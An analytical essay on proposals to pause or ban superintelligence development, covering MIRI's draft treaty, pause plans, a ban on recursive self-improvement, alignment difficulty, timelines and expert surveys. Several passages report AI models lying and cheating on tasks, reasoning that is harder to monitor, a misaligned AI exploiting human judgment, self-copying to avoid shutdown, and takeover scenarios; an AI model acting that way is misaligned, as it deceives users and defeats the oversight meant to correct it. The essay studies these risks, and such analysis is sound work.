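Slowing down helps only if developers can learn what they need to know in the extra time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI don't think a year or two would be nearly enough. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement, they argue that every developer should stop.

### The argument

It goes roughly as follows:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they may succeed within years. AI that can do AI research would bring the date closer.
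2. Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. An automatic training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can read a goal off those numbers or write one into them.
3. Training makes models better at pursuing goals without reliably giving them the goals their developers want. Today's models still lie to users and cheat on tasks, although developers try to prevent it.
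4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably kill everyone. It might do so deliberately, to stop people from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.
5. The hardest alignment problems will appear only when an AI is so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Developers therefore can't solve them by trial and error.
6. It makes no difference who builds the system, because no company, government or regulator knows how to align it.

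Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods. They want developers to stop and governments to agree on a worldwide ban and enforce it, by military means if all else fails. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, a page of the supplement to their book, they advise policymakers who accept the danger not to "give lab heads any sway". They ask ordinary readers to press their elected representatives and protest lawfully. The book's website collects pledges to march in Washington if 100,000 people sign up.

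Critics mostly attack the claims about training and about trial and error, which depend on how hard alignment is. But the case for a halt does not depend on the near-certainty expressed in the book's title. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by their MIRI colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others (2025), bases its case for a halt on a 10 percent chance of extinction. In the nuclear industry, for example, governments already insist on strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The paper also points out that a halt would reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI, so people who don't worry about misalignment might support it too.

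Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, but he wants to lower it by building more slowly. The 10 percent figure therefore supports a halt only if one also believes that a slower race would leave too much of the danger in place.

### Why a careful company is still reckless

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Anthropic is more cautious than other AI companies. But in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, another page of the supplement, they say that Anthropic benefits from observers "grading on a curve". In a normal industry, they argue, nobody would praise a firm's restraint if its chief executive admitted that it was endangering billions of lives.

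The main reason some researchers want to stop first is technical. Caution helps people who know roughly what they are guarding against, but if no team can align superintelligence with modern methods, even the most careful team will fail.

They also criticize Anthropic's conduct, calling its plans vague and saying that it changes its voluntary commitments when it can't meet them. They find it disingenuous that Amodei, given his estimate of the risk, told Congress that AI models are like cars and airplanes, useful machines that can kill if people design them badly. They write that a company should be "begging world leaders to put an end to the suicide race" if it believes its rivals are forcing it to race.

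They also don't expect the market to drive careless developers out of business. Volkswagen and Boeing are still very large companies, even though Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years and Boeing's management played down a flaw in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people.

In the LessWrong post *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, Raemon (2026) tries harder to describe how this looks from inside the company. Anthropic's staff hear critics accuse them of thinking alignment is easy, and they know they don't think that. Raemon argues instead that the problem may be so hard that Anthropic's whole strategy can't work, however much effort its staff put in. Startup founders usually overrate their plans, which is normally tolerable because even a failed plan often produces something valuable. It is much less tolerable in a company that plans to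 race to the edge of what it can safely align and then stop.

This is a good argument against relying on Anthropic's confidence in itself. The technical argument is strong only if alignment is extremely hard. If it is moderately hard, a careful developer may succeed where a careless one would fail, and treating them alike would be a serious mistake. Amodei has also done part of what Yudkowsky and Soares ask, since he now wants a law that would bind every developer, but his aim is to slow the race, not to end it as they want.

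### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI published the international agreement in November 2025. Its staff had already drafted a treaty for the supplement. In that supplement, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* mentions that members of Congress had asked for concrete proposals.

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other countries would join later. The central limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives these thresholds:

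| Computing power used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | The developer reports its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run |
| More than 10^23 operations in later training of an existing model | Prohibited |
| More than 10^24 operations in total | Prohibited |

These limits are very low. The law Anthropic has proposed would apply from 10^25 operations, ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one even at that scale.

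Countries would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they would need roughly two to four years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group of chips small enough to be exempt could not quickly train a prohibited model.

An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would decide unanimously, while a technical body tracked chips and supervised training. Countries could demand inspections at short notice. If a country found credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence, it could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, a narrow cyber or military attack on the facility. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

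The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments should lift it only when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to do the work.

The agreement binds governments, and the paper proposing it doubts that anyone stopping alone would achieve much. It estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by the United States and China without the rest of the world would probably gain a couple of years. By that reasoning, one company's withdrawal would gain almost no time.

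*A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one frontier developer, no matter which, should close and announce that it doesn't want to be responsible for "building the thing that kills us all". The hope is that governments and rivals would find it hard to ignore such an announcement from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It might well change the politics, but a company can shut down only once, and its rivals would probably hire its researchers.

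### Pause, then talk to China

The AI Futures Project puts the pause before the agreement. Lifland sets out the order:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. Resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race whatever happens. Even then, go as slowly as possible without losing to China, and try to slow China down as well.

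Under this plan, the United States would stop before China, but no American company would have to stop before its American rivals. The third step makes the plan easier to accept than an unconditional halt for anyone who fears a Chinese victory. But it makes negotiation harder, because China would know that the pause was temporary and might wait to see how long it lasted.

The AI Futures Project would accept an agreement like MIRI's, but it has also published a detailed alternative. Its scenario *AI 2040* describes how decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this Plan A because it is recommending it rather than predicting it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal. The two countries regulate frontier AI jointly, so each can take time over safety without worrying that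 the other is cutting corners. Unlike MIRI's agreement, which would stop development until the danger has passed, Plan A lets development continue under joint supervision.

### Banning self-improvement alone

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic's shares began trading and more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. Police arrested about four of them, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September, was among the protesters. The protesters' main demand was a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Two months earlier, *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), by the AI governance organisations CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, had urged governments to limit it.

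Ban RSI's *Sacramento rally, Monday, Dec 7* (2026) describes a ban that would stop large companies from using any AI more powerful than today's to help with AI research. Companies would have to build safeguards into stronger models to stop the models from doing this work, much as they now try to stop models from helping hackers, and testers would try to break the safeguards. Companies could still use strong models for monitoring, and for safety research that clearly doesn't make AI more powerful. The campaign would like a treaty to include these rules.

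For any model stronger than today's, this amounts to a permanent waiting period. Companies could still train better models, and the campaigners say progress would continue at its "current brisk pace" but would not keep getting faster. Because companies could still reach superhuman AI with people doing more of the work, the campaign also wants a pause before that point if alignment remains poorly understood. It would prefer a full, coordinated pause now and regards the ban as an easier first step.

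The campaigners are "not asking for a unilateral pause", but they want each company to announce a plan for avoiding self-improvement and to press its rivals or lawmakers to follow. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, goes further in the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He calls on Anthropic to stop the drive for self-improvement immediately and to push for a law that would make its competitors do the same.

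Aguirre's demand would hurt a company much less than shutting down. Anthropic could keep its products and continue its large training runs. But it would fall further behind in research every month that its rivals did not follow, and without a law they would not have to.

### From six months to an open-ended ban

The best-known demand of 2023 came in March, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed it. AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company to sign. The companies did not pause. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs.

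Others turned that idea into legal text. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drafted that November, borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

The Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Statement followed in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell, but no AI company leader had signed by the end of that month.

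The 2025 demand is much stronger in one way, because it has no end date. It is also easier to sign, because it prohibits something nobody has built yet, whereas the earlier letter called on companies to halt particular work immediately. The statement does not specify how close to superintelligence a company may go. MIRI's thresholds and the ban on self-improvement are meant to fill that gap.

### What researchers would do with the time

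Amodei dismisses the 2023 pause because that year's models were too weak to learn from. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

He is probably right about the experiments. Researchers have learned a great deal from the misbehaviour of later models, and they could not have learned it from GPT-4. But some of the work a halt requires does not depend on strong models. Governments could have used the time to learn how to track chips and check what companies do with them, and they still can't do either reliably.

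His objection is also much weaker in 2026, because he now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". One could still argue that researchers will learn even more from next year's models. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so a plan to stop at the last safe moment may miss it. A late halt is also harder to enforce. Before anyone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors need only prevent certain training runs. Afterwards, they would have to control every copy of the model and every computer that could run it.

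### Whether progress would rebound or move elsewhere

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), an essay by Nora Belrose on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the best-known case against a halt. Belrose argued that alignment researchers learn from working with new models, so a pause would leave them studying old ones. Chips and ideas would accumulate during the pause, and capabilities would jump when it ended. In practice, a pause would also not cover every country, so development would move to countries less concerned about safety.

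MIRI accepts much of this as a criticism of partial pauses. It says the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year as methods improve. If governments limited only training, five more years of research at that rate would cut the requirement by a factor of about 240. After ten years, a training run that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 2 × 10^19, which one home computer could do in a few days, so inspecting data centres would be useless.

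For this reason the agreement also restricts research. Governments could prohibit work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, with exceptions for narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. The proposal acknowledges that banning research is normally a bad idea. The rule would also have to catch rare breakthroughs. By one estimate, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

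That would reduce the stock of unused ideas, but most of the chips would remain. A country that withdrew could restart quickly with the hardware it already had. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that destroying the chips and the factories might make a restart take a decade or more. They decided against it to keep the plan politically possible and let people keep using existing AI.

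Supporters of a halt also point out that governments able to impose the limits could loosen them gradually. This is a good answer if the halt ends by agreement. If the halt collapses instead, the rebound that Belrose described would follow, and governments would trust one another less than before.

Amodei worries that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to race, since the winner would die along with everyone else. But other governments would have to be persuaded that the winner would die too, which many AI researchers doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a leader who saw a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of extinction might well go ahead.

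Ban RSI offers a more practical reply. The campaigners say American companies protect their research so badly that China can steal whatever they discover. They cite a small startup that took 12 hours to break into Anthropic's internal messaging system. If they are right, racing does less to keep America ahead of China than supporters of racing think, though the US lead is also in dispute.

### The benefits people would lose

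Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he feels the harm of delay personally. MIRI's researchers concede that their plan gives up real benefits, although existing models and narrow medical systems would remain available.

How long a halt would be worthwhile depends heavily on one's estimate of the risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 8.3 billion people are alive and about 62 million die each year, so a 10 percent chance of extinction amounts to 830 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur in 13 years. If a halt removed the risk completely and safe superintelligence would have prevented all 62 million yearly deaths, a delay of up to 13 years would be worthwhile for people alive today. If the risk is 1 percent, Belrose and Pope's figure for an AI takeover, the limit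 is about 16 months.

Both assumptions are extreme, and they affect the result in opposite directions. But at a 10 percent risk, a halt lasting decades is hard to justify this way unless one counts future generations, as most people who study existential risk do. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is far higher, so they would accept a long delay even if only people now living counted.

The AI Futures Project tries to make the sacrifice smaller. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the project's scenario, in which the economy still grows extraordinarily fast during the slowdown and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". If AI short of superintelligence can deliver most of the benefits, waiting for the rest means giving up much less. But for years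 before 2040, the scenario also includes very powerful AI that MIRI would consider too dangerous to build.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

MIRI's researchers would monitor hardware, because software is easy to copy and hide. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory. Finding chips already in use would be harder, and intelligence agencies would have to combine sales records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips, because the technology for checking them remotely is still immature.

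Research is harder to monitor, since a researcher can have an idea anywhere. The authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the prohibited work, few enough for governments to interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research.

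These checks would probably catch a company hiding a project. They are less certain to catch a major government determined to hide one, and the authors say it is hard to predict how well the checks would work. They also admit that a state could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise computing. They argue that unrestricted development is worse, because it might leave ten or fewer people in control of superintelligence.

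Yudkowsky and Soares take encouragement from the history of nuclear weapons, which most countries have never acquired and nobody has used in war since 1945. But the comparison has a serious weakness, because a ban on superintelligence would have to work better than the nuclear treaties have. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite international opposition, and the world survived because North Korea has not used them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building superintelligence once would be enough to kill everyone.

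MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once. It imagines the United States and China first promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then opening secure channels between officials and warning each other of large training runs, and only later negotiating binding limits. Amodei notes that the White House has already taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a much smaller step than letting Chinese inspectors decide whether an American company may train a model.

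## How hard alignment is, and how much time is left

Amodei would slow AI down by a year or two, the AI Futures Project would slow it down by many years, and MIRI would stop it for decades if necessary. They disagree somewhat about how likely a catastrophe is, but that doesn't fully explain these differences. Their estimates overlap, and people who give almost the same figure recommend very different things.

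### Similar odds, different advice

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, sees a 50 percent chance of a disastrous outcome if developers move ahead as fast as they can. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their frontier algorithms until their security and alignment are ready for more capable models.

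| Who | Estimate | What the estimate covers | What they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and Pope | About 1% | A catastrophic AI takeover | Belrose opposes a pause |
| Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Works on alignment at Anthropic |
| Scher and colleagues | 10% is enough for their argument | Extinction | A worldwide halt |
| Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Slowing down by a year or two |
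| Christiano | 50% | Disaster if development continues at full speed | A pause in algorithmic progress |

These figures measure different things. Hubinger counts only outcomes in which everyone dies within ten years, while Amodei includes catastrophes that some people would survive. Christiano's figure assumes development at full speed, so it should fall if developers take his advice. The other estimates also depend on guesses about what people will do, though the researchers don't always say so. Someone who expects governments to step in could estimate a 10 percent risk while thinking the technology is just as dangerous as Christiano does.

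Anyone who puts the risk as low as 1 percent has little reason to want a long halt. Between 10 and 50 percent, the advice depends more on how much each course of action would reduce the risk, which in turn depends on how hard alignment is.

### Three views of the difficulty

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the possible difficulty of AI safety as a scale from trivial to impossible. Between those ends, in order of difficulty, are building the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme, and solving P versus NP, an open problem in theoretical computer science. Hubinger, who writes on LessWrong as evhub, uses the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He thinks the problem could well be as hard as Apollo and that researchers have seen little evidence to rule this out.

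Amodei does not use the scale, but his November essay fits its easier half. He writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, "but with the right choices, we can make them very small". These choices are mostly things a competent company knows how to attempt, such as training models carefully, looking inside them and holding them back when something seems wrong. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. A developer who accepts it should keep building, but slowly enough to do the work well. Mowshowitz writes in an earlier essay that Anthropic looks great to people who think the problems are difficult but solvable with its approaches.

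The AI Futures Project thinks that even good alignment work would run out of time. Lifland does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their research. The Apollo program took eight years to get from President Kennedy's speech to the first landing, even though it had a clear goal and engineers already understood the physics. If alignment is that hard, a slowdown of one or two years is too short, and the most useful thing a careful developer can do may be to help arrange a longer one. The project therefore advises pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiating with China.

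MIRI's researchers think current methods cannot align a superintelligence, so they see little value in applying those methods more carefully and tell developers to stop development instead.

Amodei has promised to stop if he comes to believe that safe AI is impossible, which is MIRI's case, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him. The promise doesn't cover the case that worries the AI Futures Project, in which safe AI is possible but takes longer to develop than dangerous AI. His proposals for pacing are meant to deal with that problem, but they would work only if the gap is fairly short.

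### Hubinger and Coxon

Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, are useful to compare because they agree about so much. Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Hubinger, whose own estimate of the risk is above 10 percent, replied that this was correct. In the same reply, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence.

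Hubinger still works there, though he evidently doesn't think the problem is solved. One likely reason is that he separates today's models from later ones. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers the current risks low. In the 2025 post, Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned" and said that, if he had to choose, he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection over what a typical person would want. If current models are fairly safe, researchers can learn from them before the dangerous ones arrive, and an AI company is a good place to do that.

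Coxon objected to where the work is heading. According to Nolan, he said Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". He also asked researchers at all the companies whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". The safety of this year's model is little comfort to him if the company will use it to build next year's. He and Hubinger disagree less about the danger than about whether Anthropic's work reduces it, so agreeing on a percentage wouldn't settle their disagreement.

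Coxon was at first much clearer about the danger than about the remedy. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about it, which was a reasonable criticism in September. Two months later, Coxon joined a protest with a specific main demand, a ban on recursive self-improvement.

### What experiments have found

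Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need its good behaviour to generalise to new ones. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that placed the model itself in fictional dilemmas, even though advising someone else is quite different from resisting temptation yourself. It also helped to train models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

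The same researchers tried the more direct method of training on cases like those in the test. Test scores improved, but the model did no better in separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought both methods worked.

By December Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, which include a failure of this kind, but it suggests that the successes are not yet routine. In September, Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, similarly described current techniques as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

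Lindsey also reports that models are getting harder to monitor. Developers rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that examine a model's internal activity could make up for some of this loss, and Anthropic already uses them in monitors for its products, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The team has also moved away from its earlier goal of fully explaining how a model works, partly because that proved so difficult.

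Amodei says the risk depends partly on how well developers can see what a model is doing. His own company's specialists can see something useful, but much less than they once hoped, which is awkward for his argument.

#### Letting AI do the alignment research

OpenAI and Anthropic both hope AI will help make later AI safe. If AI can do years of alignment research in months, the AI Futures Project's estimate of the time needed may be much too high.

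The best evidence for this hope is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026). They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in another model, including deception and flattery, one at a time. For each fault, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the scores and tried again. It also had to preserve most of the model's general ability, because a model can look very safe by refusing every request.

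The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a test the AI researcher had not used, to long audit conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests, and the best AI methods beat theirs. Starting the AI from the humans' ideas did not improve its results.

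This is impressive, but the faults were "well-characterized", meaning researchers already knew what was wrong and had a test for it. Chen and colleagues chose such faults partly because they could score methods objectively instead of relying on fallible human judgment. The hardest parts of aligning superintelligence can't be scored this way. If an AI proposed a way to supervise a system smarter than any human, people would have to judge the proposal themselves, and a misaligned AI could exploit their mistakes.

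Some researchers hope to align AI in small steps, with each model helping to align a slightly more capable successor. Today's fairly well-behaved models would be a good place to start. But if capability grows exponentially, the gap between successive models keeps widening, so the last steps might be much harder than the first.

Hubinger's estimates have moved in both directions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he puts the chance that pretraining alone produces a coherent misaligned model at 1 to 5 percent, down from 5 to 10 percent. He lowered it because models trained only to predict text have kept behaving like predictors as they got larger. He is more worried about reinforcement learning on long tasks, which might reward a model for gathering power and resources.

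The evidence is hard to reconcile with the view that alignment is trivial, and it also counts against the idea that training can never produce good behaviour in situations its examples don't cover. We can infer much less from it about whether the remaining work will take two years or twenty. MIRI's central claim is about systems that nobody has built, so results from current models can't refute it, and MIRI would add that the first real test could be fatal.

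### How soon AI could do the research itself

The time left to solve alignment matters as much as the time needed to solve it. The three forecast updates that the AI Futures Project published in 2026 show how quickly an informed opinion can change.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, the three wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that their dates had hardly moved but that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

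Less than three months later, the forecasts moved earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They count AI researchers as superhuman if a company would rather have them working alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at only 50 percent. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

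The main reason was an estimate from METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically. METR guessed that AI caused around 80 percent of the acceleration, and from this Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7. The figure is consistent with raising the speed-up to the power of 0.8:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of an effect this large by November was less than 4 percent. The effect is also five months ahead of their own scenario, *AI 2027*, whose schedule many readers had found alarmingly fast.

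METR was far from certain of the single figure and would not be surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. For that range, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4 times, and the low end would be far less startling.

Lifland and colleagues checked the forecast in other ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff members' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The results agree fairly well, but several rely on data from one company, and employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors.

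#### A longer estimate

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. He and Kokotajlo debated on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagreed mainly about whether better AI researchers could drive very fast progress without more chips or much new data. Kokotajlo thinks they probably could, but Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence. Erdil puts the chance of such progress over the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

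Erdil also thinks it is too early to pause. If he is right about 2040, alignment researchers have about 14 years even without a slowdown, and a pause in 2026 would use up public patience long before the most dangerous period. If Kokotajlo is right, waiting another year for better evidence could be too long.

But a chance of one in five or one in ten within three years is large for something that could end human control. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two agreed. Both thought a serious plan was needed in either case, and that America should stop antagonising China if it may later need a treaty. Erdil's forecast is a good reason both to doubt an immediate halt and to start building the means of slowing down, as the employees' letter asked in July, since governments may need years to learn how to use them.

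Whether there is enough time depends on how hard alignment is. If superhuman AI researchers would otherwise arrive in 2027, Amodei's extra year or two gives alignment researchers until about 2029. That could be enough if the remaining problems are mostly engineering, but under Lifland's view it is not nearly enough. MIRI's researchers would want a halt before superintelligence whether it was due in 2027 or 2040, so for them the date mainly determines how urgent the halt is.

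### What happens when people discuss it

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether these disagreements would shrink if people studied one another's arguments. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were experts on AI or its risks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks the participants read, talked and made forecasts, and the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project.

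The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent at the start to 0.12 percent at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI had begun to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4, so the discussion does not explain all of even this small movement.

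The worried group and the sceptics could each summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at most economically important thinking by 2100, but they differed about what would follow and how soon. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

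Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups' views closer together. One of the most useful was a finding by METR or a similar organisation that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but learning whether this had happened was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. The attack on Hugging Face is the sort of evidence they had in mind, though it did not show that AI could survive on its own while people tried to stop it.

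Some of the sceptics were also less relaxed about policy than their risk estimates suggest. One participant saw no reason to respond differently to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high".

#### A survey of 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a broader group. He emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 answered. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that people could switch off if it misbehaved, while the other saw future AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself.

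These beliefs correlated with how soon, if ever, respondents wanted artificial general intelligence. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 for the statement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8. Even so, 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

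The least worried respondents also knew least about safety research. About 63 percent of the whole sample had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts would help. It might, but worried people are also more likely to read about safety, and the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics barely changed their views after weeks of reading. The response rate was about 10 percent, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong opinions.

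Neither study provides much evidence about the disagreement among Amodei, the AI Futures Project and MIRI, who would all be on the worried side. Only about ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers. Most of them wanted artificial general intelligence "eventually, but not soon", which could mean either a gradual slowdown or a long halt.

There seems to be no published survey of existential-risk researchers on which strategy a frontier developer should follow. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed people due to attend, and 59 of them, leaders and other prominent people in the field, agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Those who expected powerful AI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation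 was weak (−0.25). The respondents ranked persuading companies among the work that most deserved more money, well above technical safety research, but the organisers did not ask what the companies should be persuaded to do.

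## Whether being ahead makes the outcome safer

In October, Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic over remarks including "you can't do safety from second place". Many people who worry about extinction believe some version of this claim.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong. A company four months behind the leader can study the same misbehaviour four months later, and much alignment research stays useful for longer than that. A company can also have influence without being in first place, as Amodei accepts. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy about half a year before Claude 3, which it presented as better than GPT-4, and rivals still followed the policy with similar frameworks.

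The better argument is that a lead gives a developer time to stop. The lead is the time a rival would need to reach the developer's present level of capability, so the developer can stop for that long before anyone overtakes it, which a company in second place cannot do.

### Spending a lead

CA23 thinks Anthropic is counting on this, and plans to stop at the limit of what it can control and "burn" its lead on alignment research. That is a critic's inference, and Amodei denies any rush to build safe AI first. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) recalls an old podcast in which Amodei went further, saying that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build much bigger models than other organisations were building.

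Amodei thinks a lead makes Anthropic's example more influential. CA23 treats a lead as time that the company can use only once. Anthropic has already used some of that time by delaying Mythos, but it did so to work on protections against hackers, and the delay doesn't show that Anthropic is planning a sprint to the brink.

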